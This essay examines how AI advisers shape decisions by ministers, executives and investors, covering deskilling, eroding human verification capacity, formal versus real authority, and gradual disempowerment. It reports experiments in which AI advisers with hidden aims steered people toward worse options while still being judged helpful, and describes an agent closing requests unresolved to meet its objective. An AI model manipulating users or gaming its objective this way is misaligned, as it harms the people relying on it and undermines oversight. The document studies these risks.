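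The agent in the farm trial had instructions to be honest, but other AI advisers may be dishonest. In an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday matters such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Some of the advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an option that was not the best available. These advisers raised the odds that people would prefer a worse option roughly five- to eightfold, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). In the financial decisions, 87% and 79% of participants still called the two kinds of adviser with a hidden aim helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one.

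People were therefore poor at noticing when an adviser was working against them, even when one option was designed to be better. An adviser with a hidden aim would be even harder to catch when a minister is choosing between two defensible budgets, because it could promote the one that served its aim without recommending anything bad.

### Executives who asked ChatGPT about a share price

Forecasts are an intermediate case because the right answer is unknown at the time of the decision but becomes known later. In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to predict Nvidia's share price one month ahead.

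*AI made executives worse at stock picking*, an article by Çelebi (2025) for the technology site Dataconomy, describes an experiment in which participants looked at a chart of a share's recent prices and made a private forecast. The researchers then split them at random into two groups, which the article says had similar expectations at the start. One group discussed the share with colleagues, while the other consulted ChatGPT and was told not to talk to anyone. Everyone then made a second forecast.

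The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their second forecasts were less accurate than their first. Those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that the authoritative tone and detail of ChatGPT's answers made people too confident.

The accuracy result depends heavily on one company. Optimism about a share proves right only if the price rises, so the same shift in opinion might have improved forecasts for another share or another month. The change in people's views is better evidence of influence, because it doesn't depend on what the market did next.

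Biases in the models themselves may explain the optimism. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models extrapolate too much from recent trends in share prices. Their forecasts are also too optimistic, and their ranges of likely outcomes are too narrow. Nvidia's share price had risen a great deal, so a model with these biases could easily have encouraged the executives.

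The experiment tested AI advice and group discussion separately, but board directors who consult an AI usually talk to each other as well. Discussion might correct the AI's optimism, or it might have no effect if every director has already asked the same model. The experiment doesn't show which would happen.

### Officials who follow advice selectively

Studies of public decisions have found less deference to machines. Public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave people a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The result was the same in two studies with ordinary citizens and a third with 1,345 civil servants.

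These results can be reconciled with the farm trial, because people may give as much weight to a human expert as to an algorithm and still give a great deal of weight to both. Herdağdelen and colleagues had no group with a human adviser, so a confident colleague who spoke first might have been just as influential as Claude. KIberblick compares the trial to anchoring, the tendency of a first suggestion to pull later judgements towards it, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s. Participants in the teacher studies also saw conflicting evidence, whereas the farm analysts mostly heard one side.

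An AI adviser can still be a bigger problem than a human colleague, even if each person trusts it no more than they would trust the colleague. It can advise thousands of offices at once, and do much of the analysis that people in those offices would use to object to its advice.

In their second study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found what they call selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from a human or an algorithm. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to bias. If so,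 that alertness may fade as people forget the scandal.

Selective adherence would make a minister's override rate a misleading measure of independence. Suppose a minister accepts the AI's findings whenever they favour the party's own programmes and sends the others back for review. The minister would reject plenty of advice, but would still be using the AI to support existing preferences and would catch its errors only in unwelcome findings. Researchers could detect this by assigning the AI's preference by coin flip and measuring its effect separately for welcome and unwelcome advice.

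Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude to measure how often the AI undermines users' own judgement about their beliefs, values or actions. The potential for this appears to be increasing. Transcripts can show a user asking an AI to settle a moral question and accepting its answer, but not what the user would have decided alone, so even an exact count of such conversations would not measure the AI's influence as the farm trial did.

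### When many institutions ask the same model

The coin flip gave different participants' agents different preferences, but in normal use everyone who asks the same model may get the same preference. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigning it a preference, it chose the same combination of options on the five decisions in 91% of runs, out of 32 possible combinations.

Suppose a finance ministry, a central bank and an independent budget office each have to choose between two defensible methods. Without AI, if their experts split evenly and work separately, all three would agree 25% of the time. If each instead has an 86% chance of choosing the method that one model favours, all three would agree about 64% of the time. Parliament might take their agreement as strong confirmation, although most of it would come from one model's preference. IT之家 reports that the researchers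 warn such a false consensus could also weaken the independence of AI safety reviews.

Organisations lose some protection against error as well. When forecasters make different mistakes, averaging their forecasts partly cancels the mistakes out. If they all use models that predict trends will continue, as Chen and colleagues found models do with share prices, the average will contain the same error. An outside forecast made with the same AI is therefore a much weaker check on a budget.

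More exact instructions can reduce a model's influence. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents analysed the same medical evidence under different descriptions. When the description named alcohol, which the models already believed was harmful, they always concluded that it caused harm. When harm contradicted their prior beliefs, they reached that conclusion 88 percentage points less often. The gap fell to 72 points when the instructions defined the effect to estimate, and to 54 when they also identified which measurements came after the exposure. A ministry could narrow the AI's discretion in the same way, but its officials would first need to know which choices matter.

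Uniformity has advantages too. Two people with the same claim should get the same answer from a welfare office, and a shared model could help with that. Differences between human experts can also reflect their politics. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) revisits a study in which many research teams analysed the same data on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The researchers' prior beliefs accounted for much of the variation in their estimates. When two AI coding agents were given instructions stating an anti-immigration belief, their average estimates barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations.

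That is reassuring for anyone worried that an AI will tell its user what they want to hear, but it also makes variety harder to restore. If a government and an opposition party each describe their beliefs to the same agent, they may get nearly the same analysis, with the same debatable choices, and neither would have a reason to question those choices.

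## Skills that fade and skills never learned

The ministry can question an AI's choice of method only if somebody there knows that another method exists. Bainbridge expected automation to weaken such knowledge in both experienced staff and their successors, but the evidence for each is different. Experienced officials may lose skills they don't use, which is called skill decay, and a refresher course may help them. It would not help a graduate who has only ever read budgets that the AI prepared, because that graduate never learned the skills.

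### What experts forget

People seem to lose unused thinking skills faster than physical ones. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 1998 meta-analysis in which Winfred Arthur and colleagues found this pattern, along with faster losses in tasks that demand accuracy. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) saw a similar pattern when they tested airline pilots in a flight simulator. Pilots who relied on automation had kept more of their skill at controlling the aircraft than of the thinking skills needed to fly by hand.

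Hand-flying depends on practice too. In a 2016 study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand, and their recent flying practice predicted their performance better than their total experience did. A long career may therefore do little to preserve the skills of someone who has stopped practising.

Budgeting is almost all thinking, so officials might lose the skill fairly quickly after they stop writing budgets. But they still argue about budgets, which may count as practice.

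### Doctors on days without AI

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to point out these growths. After that, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average.

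Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. This was a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a clear fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

It is less clear that the doctors had lost any skill. They still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, so they had plenty of practice. To rule out other trends, Budzyń and colleagues argued that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in so short a time. They suggest that doctors who were used to the AI became less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors could do better as soon as they searched harder, without the retraining that a loss of skill would require.

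Working conditions also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, as expected if those rates were partly luck. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. That difference could be chance, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

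*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study. It lists seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as other possible explanations for the study's result. In a reply to letters about their paper, the Polish researchers called the study "hypothesis-generating".

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

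| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, inexperienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| What counted as a detection | an adenoma or cancer | a polyp of at least 5 mm | a polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| While using AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, after exposure to it | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither Norwegian group had clearly changed by the end. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were somewhere between 24% lower and 12% higher than before they had used AI. The Polish estimate of 31% lower falls outside that range, but the two studies counted different things. The result for inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret. They gained many months of ordinary experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them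 did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

The two studies give a reason to test what people can do without AI, but they don't establish that a few months of AI use makes experts forget their skills.

### Learning with an AI that can do the work

The evidence on newcomers is stronger in one respect, because researchers can randomly assign who learns with AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

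The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group was not clearly faster. The gap between the groups was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. Programmers without AI met more errors and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think helped them learn.

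Results also varied with how people used the AI. Four people who had it write all the code averaged 39%. Seven who wrote the code themselves and asked the AI only about concepts averaged 65% and took only two or three minutes longer. But these groups are small, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with.

The tasks took at most 35 minutes and the quiz came straight afterwards, so the trial can't show what happens over years of work. It does suggest that experience offers little protection. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, and people at every level of experience scored lower on average with AI. Veteran politicians also take on unfamiliar work, such as budgets when they move to the finance ministry.

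Other trials show that AI can help or hinder learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes one with about a thousand high-school students. Access to an AI maths tutor raised their practice scores by 48% but lowered their scores on a later exam, taken without the tutor, by 17%. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions showed no detectable loss. In another trial, with 211 people, access to an assistant raised scores on a test taken without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. Fan concludes that none of this evidence supports a claim that AI improves or erodes skills across whole populations.

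A junior official who makes an estimate and then asks the AI to criticise it may learn more than juniors did before AI. One who asks the AI for the estimate and tidies the wording will probably learn much less but finish sooner, and the manager may not be able to tell from the memo which the official did.

### Why a better checker can leave people less able

Gan and Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University and a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, model how much skill an organisation keeps when a machine does most of its checking. They focus on verification capacity, which is people's ability to detect a specified error without their usual automated check.

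They measure it with *d′* ("d-prime"), which compares how often a reviewer catches bad proposals (hits) with how often the reviewer wrongly rejects sound ones (false alarms).

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.645. An official who catches 50% of bad proposals and rejects 5% of sound ones has a *d′* of 1.645. A colleague who catches 80% of bad proposals but rejects 40% of sound ones has a *d′* of only about 1.1, and so is worse at telling the two apart despite catching more errors. Someone who rejects everything, or rejects at random, shows no ability to tell them apart.

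Capacity then changes over time by a simple accounting rule:

*next period's capacity* = (*share that survives* × *current capacity*) + *new practice and training*

In the model, people and the automatic checker each contribute evidence, and their contributions add up when measured as *d′* squared. Extra evidence improves detection less when there is already a lot of it. Suppose an organisation pays for training that raises its reviewers' skill from 1 to 2 on this squared scale, and accepts a 5% false-alarm rate. With the weakest checker in Gan and Gan's illustration, their formula implies that the training raises detection from about 59% to 68%. With the strongest checker, detection is already 99.4%, and the same training adds about 0.2 percentage points. The training costs the same in both cases, so a sensible manager buys less of it when the checker is strong.

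The table shows the result of this after the checker has worked without interruption for a long time. When the checker fails, the organisation notices at once and starts retraining.

| Automatic checker | Human skill kept | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weakest | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| intermediate | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
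| strongest | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These results come from a simulation whose input values Gan and Gan chose, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation. They are useful because they show that a better checker can raise detection from 86.8% to 99.3% in normal times and still cut it from 75.0% to 21.5% at the start of a failure.

The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and bear all the harm from missed errors. Over a long period that includes checker failures, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest, so accepting the loss of skill is worthwhile on average. Managers who bear only part of the harm keep even less skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all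 of it.

The result depends on people and the checker doing partly the same job. Some tools instead make expert interpretation more useful, and a better tool of that kind could make training more worthwhile. The result also depends on the organisation knowing that the checker has failed. In the finance ministry, the AI that wrongly dropped the flood defences would still appear to be working, so nobody would start retraining and the recovery in the last column would not begin.

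### How much skill to hold in reserve

An organisation can promise to retrain people when its AI fails, but the training takes time and existing skill continues to fade in the meantime. Suppose reviewers need a capacity of 1 to catch errors reliably, 10% of their capacity disappears each period, and new training first helps four periods after the failure. They have to cope with the current decision and the next three using what they already know. If they start with exactly 1, their capacity falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729. To have 1 left for the fourth decision, they must start with:

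1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

Their capacity then falls from 1.372 to 1.235, 1.111, and 1. The required reserve grows quickly with the delay. If training took eight periods to help, they would need to start with about 2.09, more than twice the capacity the job requires. The 10% loss and the length of a period are hypothetical, and the rule assumes that people gain no useful practice while the checker is down and that no earlier trainees arrive in time.

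High-level decisions often allow an easier solution, because a ministry can postpone a choice or ask an outside body for help. It can also check work more strictly for a while. In the illustration, if the organisation with the strongest checker accepts false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%, it catches 50.6% of errors at the start of a failure rather than 21.5%. For the ministry, that means sending many good proposals back for another look, which is tolerable when there is time but much less so in the week before the budget vote.

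### What a minister could forget

No good measurements exist of skill decay in ministers or company directors, so we have to start from what they stop doing to work out what they could lose. A minister whose AI reads the bids and frames the options gets less practice at estimating what a hospital should cost, noticing that something is missing, or working out which assumption a forecast depends on. The minister still bargains with colleagues, judges which advisers to believe and defends the budget in parliament, so those skills should last unless AI takes over that work too.

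Many ministers never had much analytical skill to lose. The greater danger is probably that the people they rely on lose theirs. Gan and Gan draw a comparison with academic conferences, where reviewers assess individual papers and area chairs reconcile the reviews and help reach a decision. Between 2024 and 2025 the number of reviewers at ICLR, a large AI conference, more than doubled, but the number of papers per area chair still rose from 11.6 to 14.1. An organization can have plenty of people who can write assessments but too few who can reconcile conflicting ones. A minister's job is closer to the area chair's, and it gets harder if the assessments all come from one system and never conflict.

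A decline in strategic skill would be very hard to detect, because even before AI few people could tell a minister's skill from luck. Researchers still disagree about what happened to the skill of doctors in Poland, even though the doctors did over a thousand comparable colonoscopies. Gan and Gan estimate that even a test with 100 flawed cases and 100 sound ones leaves a standard error of about 0.25 in one measurement of *d′* (how well a person tells the two apart), and nobody can test a minister on 200 budgets.

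Without a record of how well ministers judged strategy before AI, neither critics nor governments can show whether ministers' judgement has declined. Smaller parts of the job are easier to measure. For example, an official can try to find wrong figures in a set of bids, and try again a year later. A good score would show that the official can still spot wrong figures, but not that they can tell when the whole strategy is mistaken.

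### Skills that nobody needs any more

Losing some skills does no harm. Few people mind that accountants have become slower at long division, because calculators are reliable and easy to replace. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue something similar about the Polish doctors. They describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise less of what the AI does reliably and focus on other tasks, such as inspecting blind spots or deciding what to do about a growth. In their view, this becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

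That test usefully separates skills that look alike. An official who can no longer build a spreadsheet with 3,000 spending lines has lost little, as long as someone can still trace a line to an invoice. Losing a rough idea of what a hospital costs is more serious, because the official would need it if the AI got the figure wrong. But that rough idea may have come from years of building the spreadsheet, so a ministry that drops the obsolete task could lose the useful knowledge too. Gan and Gan allow for other ways to learn, such as simulations or independent diagnosis, but say an organisation has to measure whether they work.

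A more radical version of the argument is that a second AI should replace the human reserve, because a retrained official may be of little use in an emergency if AI analysis becomes far better than human analysis. This may well be right for pure calculation. It is less convincing when both systems miss the same problem, or when they disagree about what to measure and somebody has to choose between them.

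### Where the next senior officials will come from

A ministry that wants people who can make high-level decisions in twenty years has to hire some of them soon. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes junior jobs as an apprenticeship, in which each routine task is worth little by itself but together the tasks teach the judgement a senior role needs. If AI does the routine tasks, employers have less reason to take on apprentices.

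Some hiring figures fit this worry. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds in US payroll data that the employment gap for young workers in occupations highly exposed to AI has widened to 19%, with no comparable gap for experienced workers. Figures from the job site Indeed, cited in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), show that US adverts for entry-level jobs fell by 7.5% in the year to May 2026, while adverts for senior jobs rose by 14.7%. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) reports that adverts for IT jobs in South Korea fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and that only 4.4% were for entry-level jobs.

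AI may not be the main cause of the decline in early-career employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive indicators rather than causal estimates. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites one study in which adverts for junior and senior posts in AI-exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel from 2022, and another in which AI adoption was not the main driver of the decline in Denmark. The evidence on new graduates is also mixed. In a spring survey included in *The Capability Transfer*, US employers planned to hire 5.6% more of them in 2026.

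*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms. Each was asked to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity, with the work randomly described as either standardised or requiring judgement. Managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior when the work required judgement, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. They also expected AI to reduce hiring over the next two years, more for juniors than for experienced staff. Firms may therefore keep hiring some juniors for difficult work while giving them fewer of the simple tasks from which earlier juniors learned.

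None of these figures cover ministries or boardrooms directly, but both recruit people who have spent years in junior and middle posts. A shortage would take a long time to appear. If a tenth of a ministry's experienced analysts left each year and nobody replaced them, almost two-thirds would still be there after four years, but only about a third after ten. By then the ministry would need years to train successors and have few people left to teach them.

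*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* suggests redesigning junior jobs around supervising and correcting AI. In a call centre, for example, a new employee might start by handling calls, move on to difficult cases, then evaluate quality and later supervise operations. The paper leaves open whether firms will pay for this or hire fewer juniors and rely on finding senior judgement elsewhere.

Correcting an AI's work could train juniors well as long as the AI makes plenty of mistakes and someone tells the juniors which corrections were right. As the AI improves, juniors will see fewer real mistakes, and the remaining ones may be too subtle for a beginner. An employer would then have to give juniors some problems to solve alone, even though the AI could do the work faster and a competitor may hire them once they are trained.

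## Who really decides: formal and real authority

Even if a ministry trains its junior officials well, their judgement may change nothing because they lack the power to decide. Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how a subordinate can gain real authority while the boss keeps all the formal authority.

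### Why an uninformed minister approves

Their model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who makes proposals. Take the finance minister as the principal and the AI budget system as the agent. They face several possible budgets that look alike until somebody investigates, and at least one would be a disaster. The minister either learns all the facts, with probability *E*, or learns nothing. The agent learns them with probability *e*. Three things can happen:

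- If the minister knows the facts, the minister picks the budget that best serves their own aims, whatever the agent proposes.
- If only the agent knows them, the minister approves its proposal, because a blind choice might be the disaster.
- If neither knows them, nothing goes ahead.

The agent has real authority in the second case, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

How hard the minister should investigate depends partly on how well the agent's aims match the minister's. Let the best budget be worth 1 to the minister, and let *α* be what the agent's favourite budget is worth to the minister on average. Suppose investigating costs *E*²/2, so that each step closer to certainty costs more than the last. The minister can then expect:

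*payoff* = *E* + (1 − *E*)*eα* − *E*²/2

This is highest when *E* = 1 − *αe*. The minister therefore investigates less when the agent knows more or shares more of the minister's aims.

| Agent | *α* | *e* | Minister knows and decides | Minister approves the agent's choice | Nothing goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| modest | 0.6 | 0.5 | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| closer aims only | 0.9 | 0.5 | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
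| more knowledge only | 0.6 | 0.95 | 43% | 54% | 3% |
| closer aims and more knowledge | 0.9 | 0.95 | about 15% | 81% | 4% |

The minister's formal authority is the same in every row. Given the effort that investigating is assumed to take, the agent's real authority is *αe*², so it depends more on the agent's knowledge (*e*) than on how closely its aims match the minister's (*α*). An AI that becomes much better informed can therefore take over most decisions even if its aims match the minister's no better than before.

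The minister's expected payoff rises from 0.50 with no agent to about 0.55 with the modest agent and 0.87 with the best one. In this model, rubber-stamping is a sensible response to good advice and, as in the earlier calculation of whether to check, doesn't require anyone to be lazy.

Working conditions can shift authority in the same way. If the minister has to divide the same effort among ten such decisions, the chance of knowing the facts about any one of them falls from 70% to 7%, and the modest agent's real authority rises from 15% to 46.5%. Sharing responsibility, as company boards do, can also help the agent. If two equal owners split the benefit of a good decision, each has less reason to investigate, and the chance that at least one knows the facts falls from 70% to about 45%. Aghion and Tirole also show that a principal investigates less when the decision is urgent.

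### What changes when the agent is an AI

In the original model, subordinates who expect the boss to overrule them make less effort, so bosses sometimes give away formal authority to encourage initiative. An AI system presumably doesn't make less effort when a minister overrules it, so leaders can keep the right to decide without making the AI less useful. This may be one reason governments that give AI systems seats in cabinets leave the final say to people.

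An AI's aims also diverge from its principal's for different reasons than a human manager's do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an artificial agent optimises the objective somebody wrote down and doesn't want leisure, perks or a bigger department. An agent told to resolve customers' requests quickly may therefore close them unresolved. It may also act on information that the principal never sees and would have rejected. Employers can use pay to bring human managers' aims closer to the owners', but this doesn't work for an AI with a badly written objective.

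More seriously, the model assumes that the minister knows *α*. Suppose the minister believes the best-informed agent has an *α* of 0.9, but the true figure is 0.2. The minister still investigates only about 15% of the time and gets a payoff of 0.30, which is worse than having no AI. A minister who knew the true figure would investigate 81% of the time and get 0.52. In this example, a well-informed AI can hurt the minister only if the minister misjudges how far to trust it, but the harm can then be large.

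The model also assumes that the minister can learn the facts independently of the agent. When the AI also writes the briefing, extra hours of reading may not raise *E* much.

Delegation may also involve more than two parties. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) lists delegation to sub-agents among the lasting problems of agency, and a budget system could pass work to other agents that nobody in the ministry chose. The company that trained the model also influences the decisions. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, calls this "stacked delegation", in which an organisation delegates judgement to a system whose limits an outside vendor has set. The organisation can change its instructions to the system, but not the model's training.

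Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, measures how hard it is to redirect such a system. Suppose the system recommends option B 90% of the time when asked neutrally. To make it favour option A, the organisation has to shift the system's behaviour by at least 0.51 on a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The minimum shift rises to 1.61 if the system starts at 99%, and to 2.76 if it starts at 99.9%. Training limits how large a shift is possible.

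Park used 20 business scenarios with two options each to compare versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after the training that instils values such as safety and honesty. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances gave it a legitimate reason. Leading commercial models were at least as rigid. In a separate task, the training changed how the model ranked the interests of different groups, such as customers and employees.

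Some of this rigidity is useful, because few people want an adviser that will recommend hiding a safety risk if asked in the right way. The scenarios deliberately set business aims against values like safety, so the result may not apply to an ordinary choice between flood defences and a railway. A minister can still choose option A whatever the system recommends, but may have to defend the choice without any analysis if the system won't make the case for it.

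### Rulers and their officials

In the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber thought a political master facing trained officials was like a dilettante facing experts, whether the master was a king, a parliament or a whole people. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees abolishing serfdom, but they came to nothing because officials treated them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

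Weber also argued that an absolute monarch could be weaker than a constitutional one. The absolute monarch got information only from his officials, while a constitutional king could also learn from public criticism of those officials. By the same reasoning, an AI-advised minister who faces a free press and a hostile opposition may keep more control than a dictator with the same system.

Weber saw officials keep their knowledge secret to protect their position. An AI system may have no such motive, but its reasoning can be just as hard for an outsider to follow.

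### Investors who vote as advised

Shareholders of American companies vote each year on directors, executive pay and other matters. A large fund manager may have to vote at thousands of meetings, so many pay a proxy adviser for recommendations. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, dominate the business. Roughly a quarter of mutual funds rely entirely on ISS's recommendations when voting, according to ECGI, a research institute on corporate governance. An older review by ACCF, a critic of the advisers, found that 175 investment managers, together managing more than $5 trillion, followed ISS over 95% of the time.

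These managers own or control the votes, but ISS may hold much of the real authority. As with other approval rates, though, high agreement doesn't prove the managers have given up control. ECGI also describes research by Edwin Hu, Nadya Malenko and Jonathon Zytnick, in which about 80% of funds received customised advice that differed from the adviser's standard recommendation on more than 20% of ballots. If a fund has chosen its own voting policy and the adviser just applies it, the fund is still deciding. Smaller investors have less choice. Georgetown University's *Proxy Advisors* (2026) notes that concern about undue influence is strongest for firms that can't afford much research of their own.

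The rules meant to protect investors helped to create this dependence. Daly (2026), in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, traces it to a 1988 letter in which the US Department of Labor treated voting as part of a pension manager's duty to clients. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), where Daly is a senior official, adopted a related rule in 2003. Over time, almost every investment adviser promised to vote on everything, but few could study every question, so they bought recommendations. Like the overloaded minister, someone who must make every decision in person can end up giving an agent more real authority than someone who must make only a few.

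In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion, replaced both proxy advisers with an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ. Fortune (2026) called it the first such move by a major asset manager. The platform analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026, *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*). JPMorgan as a company has probably gained control, since it can now change how the system works. Its portfolio managers may not have gained any, since they still receive recommendations, now from software instead of ISS.

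The adviser Glass Lewis agreed in September to merge with Clarity AI, a sustainability data company, according to *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre* (Dina, 2026). Glass Lewis also plans to stop issuing standard voting guidelines in 2027 and tailor its advice to each investor, IPE reports.

The SEC has tried to reduce the number of votes managers cast without thinking. Under its guidance of 2 December 2026, an investment adviser and client can agree that the adviser will abstain, not vote at all, copy the overall result of other shareholders' votes, or let the fund's own investors choose. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said advisers remain responsible for their decisions even when they use proxy firms (EconoTimes, *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes*, 2026). Daly has called AI a "compelling opportunity" for handling so many votes,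 but said systems that can carry out their own recommendations shouldn't replace human judgement (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes*, 2026).

### When refusing costs too much

In the basic model, an informed principal can overrule the agent without losing anything. Aghion and Tirole also consider a version in which overruling the agent has a downside, so the principal does it only when a lot is at stake. If the downside of refusing always outweighs the benefit, even a well-informed minister will accept what the AI proposes.

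Competition is one source of pressure to review AI recommendations quickly. A company that takes a week to review each one may lose customers to a rival that takes an hour. A finance ministry faces less of this pressure because it has no rival for its work, but governments do compete for investment and military advantage.

Competition can also make decisions more urgent. A central bank facing a run on deposits may have to respond within minutes if investors' AI systems move the money. As others act faster, people can safely make fewer decisions slowly.

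Leaders may also depend on AI for work that nobody else can do. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) argues that once AI has replaced human expertise, lost skills and money already spent make it hard for a government to take back what it has delegated. A minister may know that the AI's budget is wrong and still sign it, because the people who could have drafted another left years ago.

Finally, overriding the AI can expose an official to more blame. Suppose an official would be blamed five times as much for wrongly overriding the AI as for wrongly following it. If either the AI or the official must be right, then to minimize blame the official should override only when more than 83% sure that the AI is wrong. With equal blame, the threshold would be 50%. The factor of five is invented, but proxy voting provides some evidence that people seek this kind of protection. Daly acknowledges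 that the SEC's past actions may have led investment advisers to treat proxy firms' services as a "de facto regulatory safe harbor". Advisers could defend a vote by pointing to the firm that had recommended it.

But following the machine doesn't always protect the person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the person protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, the operators took much of the blame, although confusing instruments and automation had contributed.

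Ministers and chief executives can avoid this role more easily than pilots, because they can often pass the blame to the official who signed the file, who may be the more likely crumple zone. A senior leader can also use the AI as an excuse for an unpopular choice they wanted anyway, and so escape the blame for a decision they controlled.

Courts could match liability to real authority. Aghion and Tirole cite a growing view among legal specialists that directors and parent companies should carry more liability when they oversee fewer activities, since they can then control each one better. This seems fairer to someone who had no real control, but a leader could reduce their liability by taking on too much work and remaining ignorant.

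### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that pressures like these could make humanity lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI seizes power. They say these systems serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems need human work and thought to function, so they can't neglect people entirely.

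If AI does most of the work, the second reason weakens. Wages make up about 60% of US output, and consumer spending about 70%. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what people want. A state funded by taxes on AI companies' profits has less need to keep its citizens content. Each loss can speed up the others, because companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion.

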